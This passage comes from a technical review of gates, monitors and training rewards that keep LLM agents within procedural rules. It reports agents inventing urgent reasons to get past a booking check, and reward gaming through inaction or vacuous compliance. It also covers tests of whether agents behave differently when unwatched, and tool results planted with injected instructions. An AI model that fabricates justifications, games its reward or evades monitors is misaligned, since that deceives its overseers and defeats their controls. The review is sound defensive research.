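To find out why judges fail, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial traces in which every step names a random animal, shape, colour and number. The events are easy to recognise, and a model can't predict the next one from learned patterns, such as a payment following an invoice. The models had to decide whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

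The simple rule was "eventually (A and next eventually B)". The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, all ending in the same event. For each rule, the researchers varied one feature of the task at a time:

| What they varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and ended near 50%; the strongest models stayed accurate | the strongest models also got worse; smaller models fell to 50% |
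| Rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | accuracy fell, especially for smaller models | the strongest models also got worse |
| Number of objects described at each step | smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models also got worse |

Each setting used 40 samples across 10 random seeds. A separate test compared rules written in informal English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula added. No version reliably improved accuracy. TRAC was not run on the artificial traces, because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

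Traces became longer as the gap between events grew, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of length and gap on the models' accuracy. In the complex test with several rules, the typical gap rose from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five, then fell to 40 with twenty. A drop in accuracy between one rule and five could therefore come from the larger gap rather than the added rules.

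The study also used older models, the strongest named being GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may not lose accuracy at the same points. The test allowed no tools, whereas a current agent could write a short program to check the order of events. That program would itself be a monitor, and somebody would still have to verify that it encoded the right rule.

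## Blocking and guiding an agent during a run

Blocking calls enforces some obligations better than others. A gate can stop a payment before any money moves, but it cannot produce a missing receipt.

### Obligations that blocking can enforce

Elkoussy and Perez call a constraint enforceable if an unfinished run can break it in a way that no later action can repair. The gate then only has to refuse the call that would break the constraint. The lookup prerequisite is enforceable, but the receipt duty is not.

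MENTOR refuses `done` while a duty is open, which makes the duty a prerequisite for finishing but doesn't ensure that the agent fulfils it. The agent can spend its remaining calls on something else, or crash. In their main tests, Anand and colleagues allowed agents 40 calls and had MENTOR stop refusing `done` after 25, so an agent could still finish with a duty open.

The software can guarantee a receipt only if it can file one itself. WhyEnf, a tool that Hublet, Lima and colleagues presented in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), enforces policies written in MFOTL. The engineer declares which events the tool can prevent, which it can cause and which it can only observe. The tool accepts a policy only if it can establish that preventing and causing those events is enough to enforce it.

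The tool can enforce the rule "if the agent pays p, then X" by suppressing the payment or by making X true. If X is an earlier lookup that didn't happen, the tool can only suppress the payment, because it can't insert a lookup into the past. If X is a receipt within an hour, the tool can let the payment through and file the receipt itself just before the hour ends. It needs a timer to do this, because a gate that only responds to the agent's proposed calls could miss the deadline if the agent proposes no call at that moment.

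| Obligation | What the software can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the payee before paying | suppress the payment | the agent never does the lookup, and the supplier stays unpaid |
| File a receipt before the run ends | suppress done | the agent runs out of calls |
| File a receipt within an hour | cause the receipt | the receipt system is down |
| The supplier's bank details must not change after the lookup | nothing, because the supplier makes the change | the details change |

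The engineer can make the last rule enforceable by rewriting it to be about the agent's own action, as in "don't pay if the details have changed since the lookup".

To cause an action, the software also needs the action's arguments. It can fill in a receipt from the payment record, but to book a flight it would have to choose one. Gates for language-model agents therefore usually advise the agent to take the missing action and let it choose the arguments.

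### Calls that make a violation unavoidable

An agent's own calls can make two rules impossible to satisfy together, as the outside event did in the earlier fraud-warning example. Suppose the agent must pay an invoice before it finishes, and must never pay from an account after closing it. If it closes the account while the invoice is unpaid, it has not yet broken either rule, but it can no longer finish without breaking one.

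MENTOR looks for such calls before deployment. It treats its graph of remaining requirements as a game between the agent and its environment. At some points in the graph the agent chooses a call, and at others the environment determines the result, such as whether a payment succeeds. Anand and colleagues then compute a "strategy template", which marks the unsafe and progressing calls at each of the agent's points. Unsafe calls break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, while progressing calls bring an open duty closer to fulfilment.

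For the invoice example, the marks would be:

| Situation | Pay | Close the account | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice unpaid, account open | progressing | unsafe | unsafe |
| Invoice unpaid, account closed | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| Invoice paid, account open | safe | safe | progressing |
| Invoice paid, account closed | unsafe | – | progressing |

Working backwards from the possible endings shows which calls are unsafe. In the second row, no sequence of calls leads to an acceptable ending, so any call that leads to that row is unsafe. Closing the account is therefore unsafe in the first row but safe in the third. Calls with no mark, such as looking up another supplier, remain available throughout because the rules don't need to restrict them.

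Blocking and guiding an agent can't guarantee that it fulfills its duty, because its environment may prevent it from doing so, as when a bank rejects every payment. Anand and colleagues describe a call as safe if it leaves at least one compliant way to complete the run. This is weaker than a guarantee that the agent can reach a compliant ending whatever its tools return.

### A blocked booking

In the travel manual from the earlier sections, a user wants to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The gate handles the agent's proposals as follows:

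| Step | Proposed call | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | book a train | blocked: check the distance first |
| 2 | book a flight | blocked for the same reason |
| 3 | check the distance | allowed: the result is 700 km, and the booking is still open |
| 4 | book a business-class flight | blocked: book the same route in economy |
| 5 | book an economy flight | allowed: the airline confirms, and the duty is fulfilled |

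At step 1, the template marks "done" and both kinds of booking as unsafe, and the distance check as progressing. When the gate blocks a call, it returns the sentence of the manual that the call would break and a complete call, including the two cities, that the agent can make instead. After step 3, the gate lets the result through and adds a reminder of the open duty.

Step 4 passes the template because the duty now requires a flight booking, but it fails the constraint on arguments. MENTOR then uses its solver to find argument values that satisfy the constraint. The solver keeps the route and changes the class to economy.

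When agents without a guard requested business class, the booking tool refused with a message that an urgent reason was required, and the agents often invented one. MENTOR instead suggests an economy ticket, which gives the agent a way to finish honestly. In the one run where an agent under MENTOR still made up a reason, the gate blocked the booking because the user's request contained no such reason.

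### Text advice and token probabilities

Text advice can be given to any model, but it only helps if the agent follows it. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 tries to treat a patient with low magnesium. The agent tries to hand over milk without checking the inventory, so the gate blocks the call and suggests checking it. Instead, the agent listens to the patient and then tries to consult the head doctor. The gate blocks that call too, and the agent offers the milk again. The run ends with the patient untreated.

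If the operator can access the model's next-token probabilities, MENTOR can intervene while the model is writing the call. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can only lead to unsafe tool names. If a token continues a progressing call, MENTOR raises its probability from p to p + 0.5b, where b starts at 1 and grows by one each time the agent makes some other call. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

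Suppose the payment agent must still issue a receipt, each tool name is a single token, and the model gives lookup a probability of 0.6, receipt 0.2 and done 0.2. The gate sets done to zero and raises receipt to 0.7. After rescaling, receipt has a probability of 0.7/1.3, or about 54%, and lookup has about 46%. If the agent chooses lookup and the model's original probabilities stay the same, b rises to 2 and the probability of receipt rises to 1.2/1.8, or about 67%.

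With this method, Llama 3.1 could no longer propose the milk. It checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient successfully.

Changing the probabilities doesn't guarantee a compliant call, because the method restricts each argument separately and the model can still combine two values that are acceptable alone but not together. So MENTOR also checks the finished call. Engineers also have to adapt the method to each model's format for tool calls.

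The following table shows Pass^5, the chance that all five runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would score only 59%, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The four domains come from the MANTRA benchmark, and GPT-4.1 was the labeller.

| Domain | Llama 3.1, text | Llama 3.1, tokens | Qwen3.6, text | Qwen3.6, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 21% | 38% | 70% | 66% |
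| Sneaky Sasquatch | 9% | 42% | 65% | 58% |
| Retail | 18% | 30% | 39% | 18% |
| Airline | 36% | 57% | 64% | 55% |

The weaker model did better with changed probabilities and the stronger one with text. Anand and colleagues conclude that text suits agents that can act on feedback. But on a second benchmark, AgentOrca, Llama 3.1 did much better with text, scoring 76% against 43% in banking and 85% against 59% in healthcare. Which method works better may depend on the task as much as on the model.

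Forcing tokens can also do harm. Qwen3.6's 18% in retail is lower than both figures the study gives for the same model without a guard, 21% in one table and 39% in another.

### MENTOR's results against other guards

Gemma 4, another small model, had these Pass^5 scores under the various guards:

| Guard | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
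| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR, text | 72% | 40% |
| MENTOR, token probabilities | 57% | 25% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 7 percentage points, so some of these differences could be chance. The 40% for retail is doubtful because other tables in the same study give 25% or 26% for what appears to be the same setup. Those tables also give a 31% or 33% chance that three attempts all succeed, and in one set of runs the chance that five all succeed can't be higher than that. With 25%, MENTOR's text version would still be ahead of the other guards in retail, but not by much.

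The commercial models GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved with MENTOR's text advice:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no guard | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, no guard | Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Anand and colleagues report that small open-weight models with MENTOR outperform commercial models that run without a guard. Gemma 4's 72% in Operations supports this, but both commercial models are small, cheap members of their model families, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest models.

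The largest gains were on AgentOrca. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 never succeeded in all five runs of any task there, but with text advice it reached the 76% and 85% mentioned above. MENTOR didn't always beat the other guards. On a slightly smaller set of Operations tasks, Qwen3.6 scored 77% with AgentSpec and 70% with MENTOR, a difference within the margin of error.

A gate can also make an agent use the result of an earlier call. In a hospital task from the SOP-Bench benchmark, the agent has to look up a patient's insurance status and then pass it to a registration tool. The benchmark's scorer doesn't check the arguments of calls, and in runs that it counted as successful, the registration differed from the lookup results 68% of the time for Qwen3 and 48% of the time for Llama 3.1. With MENTOR's text version, no registrations differed, because one of its rules blocks a registration that doesn't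 match.

### Solver checks during generation

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which computes no game in advance. It poses a logical question about each proposed call while the model is writing it:

1. The model writes a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. Agent-C retrieves the facts about the tools' state that the rules need.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into first-order logic. A solver searches for a continuation of the run that satisfies everything.
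4. If the solver finds one, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call's tokens and the model tries again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

The solver considers the rest of the run, so it would also reject closing the account before paying the invoice if both rules are in the specification. A call goes through only if the solver finds a continuation, so a solver timeout also blocks the call.

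In one test, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to PayPal and threatens to complain. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still attempted the PayPal refund. Under Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

Duties receive weaker protection. When the model stops calling tools and writes its final reply, the solver checks whether the run may end there. If a duty is open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state. The proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end without this error.

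Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each area, they also wrote 17 tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break the policy. Conformance is the share of τ-bench tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Utility is the share in which it followed the policy and completed the task. Harm is the share of the added tasks in which the user got the forbidden result.

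| Agent and guard | Retail: conformance / utility / harm | Airline: conformance / utility / harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% / 25.5% / 13.7% | 35.3% / 17.3% / 5.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% / 9.6% / 19.6% | 69.4% / 17.0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% / 37.4% / 2.0% | 79.3% / 38.7% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% / 53.3% / 0% | 100% / 35.8% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% / 76.5% / 29.4% | 70.0% / 42.0% / 11.8% |
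| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% / 80.5% / 0% | 100% / 43.5% / 0% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% / 71.0% / 3.9% | 71.3% / 38.0% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% / 73.6% / 0% | 100% / 42.8% / 0% |

Agent-C did not lower the agents' utility compared with no guard, and it raised Qwen3-32B's utility a lot. Part of that gain follows from the definition of utility, which counts only completed tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B followed the retail policy in 37.7% of tasks, so its utility could not exceed 37.7%. In the airline domain, AgentSpec gave Qwen3-32B slightly higher utility than Agent-C did.

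The design should produce perfect conformance, since no call runs unless it fits the formulas. The formulas and the recorded events can still be wrong, and user confirmation is a weak point. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval in the trace. An agent that misreads the customer could record an approval the customer never gave, and the trace would still satisfy the formula.

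Deleting only the faulty tokens also worked better than prompting the model again from the start. Agent-C has to re-prompt closed models because their token probabilities are not available. When the researchers used this method with Qwen3-8B, retail utility fell from 42.1% to 36.5% and the average output grew from 359 to 600 tokens.

### Acting on a predicted violation

A gate waits until the agent proposes a forbidden call. Alamdari and colleagues tested monitors that try to act sooner. At each step, the program has the model generate several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiments, and runs the monitor on each. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that contain a violation. If two of five do, the risk is 40%. When the risk exceeds a threshold, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

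- **Resampling**: it generates five outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminding**: it adds the unfulfilled part of the threatened rule to the prompt, in English, and tells the model to double-check.
- **Switching**: it takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to obey the rules but no instructions about the task.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in the delivery, cooking and science games described in the previous section. The agents saw the rules at every step but still broke some of them. For every combination of model and game, at least one intervention reduced the rate of violations, and the researchers report no significant loss of reward.

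That is encouraging, but "at least one" means the best method may differ from case to case. An operator has to choose a method before seeing the results, and may choose one that doesn't help. These interventions also make violations less likely without ruling them out, since all five resampled outputs might break a rule. The prediction method, as defined, generates the later steps without new input from the environment, so it can miss a violation that depends on what a tool returns.

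A gate is still necessary for a rule that must never fail. Prediction could reduce how often the gate has to block a call, and it can be used to remind an agent of a duty that no single call would violate.

### Warning an agent or ending its run

Elkoussy and Perez tested what should happen after a violation. Seven models worked through 12 procedures at five levels of difficulty, with six runs of each combination, which gives 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did simple arithmetic. The three settings were:

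- **No gate**: the agent runs to the end, and the program scores the trace afterwards.
- **Warn, then allow**: the gate blocks a violating call and warns the agent. If the agent's next call is exactly the same, the gate treats this as a deliberate decision and lets it through.
- **Block, then terminate**: the gate blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

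The table shows the average compliance score.

| Model | No gate | Warn, then allow | Block, then terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
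| Average | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. The two that got slightly worse, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest scores without a gate. The average share of correct answers rose by only about two percentage points, so better compliance rarely corrected a wrong answer.

In Elkoussy and Perez's figures, termination was the worst setting for three models (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6), although they write that it was the worst for four. Termination was better than no gate for the remaining four models, but by less than 0.01 for two of them. The contrast was clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which on two of the harder procedures gave the correct answer in about 37% of runs without a gate, 40% with warnings and 17% with termination.

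The score may make termination look worse than it is in practice. A run that ends early loses points for each later call that the constraints require, and it gets no credit for preventing a harmful call, such as a transfer to a fraudster.

Allowing a repeated call has the opposite weakness, because an agent can get around a rule such as the payee lookup and pay a stranger by making the call twice. It suits rules that may be wrong or have exceptions, since the agent can insist.

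### How blocking can do harm

The most common problem Anand and colleagues saw with other guards was stalling, in which the agent keeps proposing blocked calls until it runs out of attempts. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 of Gemma 4's calls in a row, including simple flight searches, and the agent never booked anything. The language model that judged the calls blocked them for lacking the user's confirmation, which the manual requires only for certain tasks. Its input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had already blocked, so it kept repeating the same explanation.

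A correct block can still leave a task unfinished if the agent has no guidance on what to do next. In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight booked.

Advice doesn't always prevent long series of violations. With warnings, Gemma-4-26B triggered roughly 96,000 interventions over the arguments and order of its calls across 360 runs, or about 270 per run. One call can break several constraints at once, so the number of blocked calls was lower. Elkoussy and Perez found that models rarely repeated a blocked call exactly, which suggests Gemma-4-26B kept making new mistakes.

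Ending the run removes the agent's chance to recover. An agent that queries the wrong record three times may find the right one on the fourth attempt. Elkoussy and Perez interpret a large drop in a model's score under termination as a sign that its ordinary score depended on correcting mistakes later.

Blocking is most dangerous in the middle of a transaction. Suppose the agent transfers money by withdrawing it from one account and depositing it in another. If the approval expires after the withdrawal, the gate blocks the deposit. The gate has enforced its rule, but the money is now in neither account, and ending the run would not fix that.

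An engineer can reduce this risk by having the gate check the approval for both steps before the withdrawal, and reserving the approval until the deposit is complete. The payment service could also carry out both steps as an indivisible operation. If neither is possible, the policy must include a duty to reverse an incomplete transfer, and the gate must allow the reversal even after the approval has expired.

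Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the right response may be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a human, depending on the task. Their experiment could not compare these options, because an interrupted calculation leaves nothing to repair.

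## Using compliance as a training reward

A gate stops a forbidden call but leaves the model unchanged, so the agent may propose the same call in its next run. Training can change what the agent proposes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program gives each run a numerical reward. Training then makes the choices in high-reward runs more likely. A monitor can supply part of the reward because it can score any recorded run automatically. Researchers wrote rewards in temporal logic before language-model agents existed, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) cites many examples.

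### Two runs with the same outcome

Suppose the payment agent must pay supplier A. In one run, it looks up A, pays, files a receipt and finishes. In another, it skips the lookup and copies the account number from the invoice. The number is correct, so A gets the money both times. If the reward is 1 for a correct payment and 0 otherwise, both runs get 1, and training gives the agent no reason to do the lookup. Training may even discourage lookups if they count towards a limit on calls.

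Successful runs often contain violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checked successful customer service runs for broken procedures and for poor handling of the user's request. It found at least one such fault in about 27% of GPT-5's successful runs and in more than three quarters of a Mistral model's. Sharma and colleagues found procedural violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Not all of these were serious. A frequent one was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn.

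A monitor's verdict can change the reward in several ways. One is to subtract a penalty for each violation, as in the formula that Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, gives:

> reward = success − λ × number of violations

With λ = 0.5, the run with the lookup earns a reward of 1 and the run without it earns 0.5. Another way is to use the weighted compliance score, which is 0.6 for the run without the lookup under the example weights from the section on formulas.

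The verdict can also filter the training runs, so that the model learns to imitate only successful runs that broke no rule. This helps only if many successful runs break rules. In Yu's tests, agents trained on all their successful runs broke a rule in 30.8% of new runs, compared with 28.8% for agents trained only on the compliant ones. Most of the successful runs were already compliant, so the filter removed few of them.

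### Group-relative policy optimisation

The two main experiments in this section use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each run's reward with the group's average:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

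Training makes the tokens in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If every run in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens with the two payment runs when the reward depends only on the outcome.

Now add a third run, in which the agent calls done immediately and pays nobody. It fails the task but breaks no rule, because it never triggers one. The advantages depend on the reward:

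| Reward | Looks up A, then pays | Pays without a lookup | Pays nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Outcome, minus 0.5 per violation | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Outcome, minus 1 per violation | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Minus 0.5 per violation, outcome ignored | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 |

Rewarding only the outcome encourages the unverified payment as much as the verified one. With a penalty of 0.5, training neither encourages nor discourages the unverified payment, and with a penalty of 1, training discourages it. In the last row, doing nothing earns the same reward as doing the job properly.

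### AgentLTL's training experiment

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using their compliance score as the reward. They generated 300 tasks from 15 patterns, each requiring three to eight calls to tools that did fixed integer arithmetic. In one pattern, the agent calls `tool_a`, chooses between two other tools based on the result, then makes a final call. They added an unrelated call to the beginning or end of some tasks so that memorising a fixed sequence would not be enough. The model attempted each task 16 times, for 4,800 runs in total.

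The reward had three terms:

> R = 0.5 × C + 0.25 × accuracy + 0.25 × e^(−d)

C is the compliance score. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. The distance d measures how much the agent's calls differ from those in the reference run. Each missing call, extra call or wrong tool adds 1 to d, and each call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

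If the reference run for the payment task includes the lookup, the run without the lookup has C = 0.6, accuracy 1 and d = 1. Its reward is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.64, compared with 1 for the reference run. The compliance term accounts for 0.20 of the 0.36 difference, and the distance term accounts for the other 0.16.

The trained model did much better on new tasks:

| Test | Tasks | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after |
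|---|---|---|---|
| Training patterns with new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| The same, some with added calls | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.619 → 0.769 |
| Patterns absent from training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The test with unfamiliar names changed the names of both tools and arguments, so `tool_a` might become `verify_checksum`. The gain of 38 percentage points suggests that the model had not simply memorised the names, but the arithmetic and the patterns were the same as in training.

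The two patterns absent from training were a loop that runs until a total reaches a target and a series of choices between tools. Training had included shorter loops and choices in other arrangements, so this test measures whether the model can recombine familiar parts. One procedure in the full benchmark, exploring a graph with two new tools, has no counterpart in training. Accuracy on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Elkoussy and Perez consider this their strongest evidence of a transferable skill, but it comes from 30 runs of a single procedure.

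On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had often cycled through the tools without making progress, repeatedly breaking the same ordering rules, so some of the compliance gain comes from avoiding these loops. Elkoussy and Perez don't report how many calls the tasks required on average, so the figures don't rule out that the trained model sometimes stopped too early.

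Accuracy stayed at 0% after training on one procedure that combines nested loops with choices between tools. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the reward can't guide learning when a model can't produce even part of a correct run. The model got worse at a simpler nested loop, although it was one of the training patterns. It solved six of seven such tasks before training and one of seven afterwards, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez say the early success was nearly vacuous because the runs were very short and never carried out the inner loop. That explanation is hard to reconcile with six correct answers and a score that also depends on the sequence and number of calls.

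### What the compliance term contributed

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance term. The paper and its appendices report no training run that removed one of the three reward terms or rewarded only the answer. Elkoussy and Perez point out that all three terms rose together during training. This is evidence that the model wasn't raising its compliance score with compliant but useless runs, but it doesn't show which term caused the improvement.

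Rewarding only the answer might have taught the agent much of the procedure, because the tasks are built so that skipping a required call usually produces the wrong number. The payment lookup is an exception, since skipping it often leaves the outcome unchanged. Rewards from monitors would be most useful in cases like that, but this experiment contains few such cases.

Other studies have removed individual reward terms. In *ParaAgent* (2026), agents plan which tool calls can run in parallel, and one term rewards them for respecting the dependencies between calls. Removing it lowered success by 5.1 and 6.0 percentage points on two benchmarks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward for completing every required step in order. By itself, such a reward encourages extra calls, because each one is another chance to match a required step. Removing the penalty for excess calls lowered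 scores by about nine points across three benchmarks. These results show that process rewards can matter, although in both studies a better process also helps the agent complete the task.

### RLVP and rules that do not affect the outcome

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies rules that an agent can break and still succeed at its task. The motivating example is an agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf. It must not call outside business hours or skip a bank's authentication steps, even if doing so would settle the customer's dispute faster.

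The method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a separate reward for individual actions. Before each action, a rule program checks the current state. If the action breaks a rule, the program applies a penalty of −λ to its tokens. If the action fulfils an obligation, such as a required lookup, the program applies a credit of +β to its tokens. When an agent pays without a lookup and then files a correct receipt, the penalty applies to the payment, not the receipt. Training also includes a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and the action rewards fade out once the agent reliably complies.

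Li and Shi first trained agents on simulated system administration and customer service tasks. The rules required agents to verify a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. With the full method, the share of episodes without a violation rose from near zero to about 100%, while task success stayed high. The result held for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they weren't avoiding violations by becoming passive.

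The second environment was TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands inside containers and the rules penalise destructive ones, such as deleting a database. A 4-billion-parameter model had these results, averaged over five training runs:

| | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
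| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The difference in task success is within the margin of error. Violations fell by more than 80%, but the agent still averaged about two violations every three episodes, so commands that must never run would still need a gate. Both agents failed most of the tasks. Li and Shi acknowledge that the result needs testing on a more capable model, whose success rate would have more room to fall.

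### Four design rules

Li and Shi derive four rules for using penalties:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid all "unproductive steps" by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Give credit for the compliant action as well as penalising the violation.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action during training, and that neither the penalty nor the credit is easy to game.

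The first rule still allows a penalty for a neglected duty, because calling done while a receipt is outstanding is a specific action.

Another experiment shows why the fourth rule matters. To change a protected file, an agent had to read an access list and request permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the list, even when the prompt told it to. Rewards could not reinforce an action that never occurred, so every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every test task.

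Li and Shi also tried replacing the rule program with the model's own judgement of whether it had complied. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Violations stayed at about 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the rule program, and the agent never completed the task. Under the rule program, task success averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, the figures that one complete success and two complete failures would produce. Li and Shi therefore overstate the result when they call the rule program decisive in every run.

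### The inaction trap

If training penalises violations without rewarding success, doing nothing is one of the best strategies and usually the easiest to learn. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap, a form of vacuous compliance produced by training.

One experiment used compliance as a training reward for theorem proving, with a 30-billion-parameter model and a program that checks each proof step. When training only penalised invalid steps, success fell to roughly zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid invalid steps by not attempting any. With an added reward for progress, one run reached 100% success, but the other two still collapsed.

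Poorly chosen rules can have the same effect. In airline tasks modelled on τ-bench, general rules such as "confirm before calling" soon led the agent to avoid risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but the agent did no better than one trained on the outcome alone. With rules about what the policy permits, the average task reward reached 0.35, compared with 0.50 for outcome-only training. According to the study's summary, the penalties did not reduce task success, but in these tasks they did.

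The size of the penalties matters too. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model whose text was subject to several overlapping penalties that could total −0.85, while good text typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. The model learned to copy its prompt as the safest option, and the researchers had to cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. In the payment example, a penalty above 1 would make an unverified payment worse than no payment. This is appropriate if the agent can verify payments, but if the lookup tool is unreliable, the agent may learn to stop paying suppliers.

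### How the two methods differ

Both methods give the agent something to learn from when every run in a group fails. AgentLTL gives the whole run a single score, so a later mistake also lowers the credit for a correct lookup, while RLVP rewards individual actions. On a set of difficult file tasks with only an outcome reward, every run failed and received the same reward in 65% of training steps, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Adding rewards for individual actions reduced their share to 8%. But learning to follow a process doesn't guarantee success. When Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, it ran more tests and made fewer untested edits but fixed essentially no bugs.

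Inaction is a smaller risk with AgentLTL because its constraints list the calls that the agent must make. An empty run breaks most of them and is also far from the reference run. RLVP's penalties don't require the agent to do anything, so it relies on the outcome reward and the credits to discourage inaction.

To provide this protection, AgentLTL needs a reference solution that supplies the constraints, the expected answer and the distance term. The distance term can also penalise caution. If the payment agent looks up A twice, the extra call adds 1 to d, as much as skipping the lookup would. RLVP needs an outcome check, hand-written rules and a few demonstrations, but no complete solution for each task. If someone has written down the rules that matter, RLVP is therefore better suited to customer service, where many different runs are acceptable.

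## Whether trained agents follow the procedure or only pass the monitor

Suppose training raises the payment agent's compliance to 100%. The agent may now look up each payee and refuse to pay if the account number is wrong. Or it may make the lookup call and ignore the answer, or it may have stopped paying suppliers. If the rule only requires "once lookup(p)", the monitor finds no violation in any of these cases.

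An agent has internalised a procedure if it follows the procedure, including its purpose and its conditions, where no gate enforces it and the training checks don't reach. Five tests help to distinguish this from merely satisfying the monitor:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the gate off | The agent proposes fewer forbidden calls | Whether it follows parts of the policy that the rules miss |
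| 2. Use new tools and rules | It learned more than a list of tool names | Whether the new rules merely resemble the old ones |
| 3. Offer the same action where the policy permits it and where the policy forbids it | It hasn't simply stopped using the tool | Whether it makes the distinction for the right reason |
| 4. Make a verification step fail | The result affects its next action | Whether the check was thorough |
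| 5. Let it believe that nobody is checking | Its compliance doesn't depend on being watched | Whether it really believed this |

An agent that never pays anybody passes the first test and fails the third, so one test is not enough.

### Training on a gate's verdicts

Most of the evidence on the first three tests comes from *Policy-Verified Self-Training*. In its main experiment, Yu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo's banking, travel and workspace tasks, with an attacker's instructions planted in some tool results.

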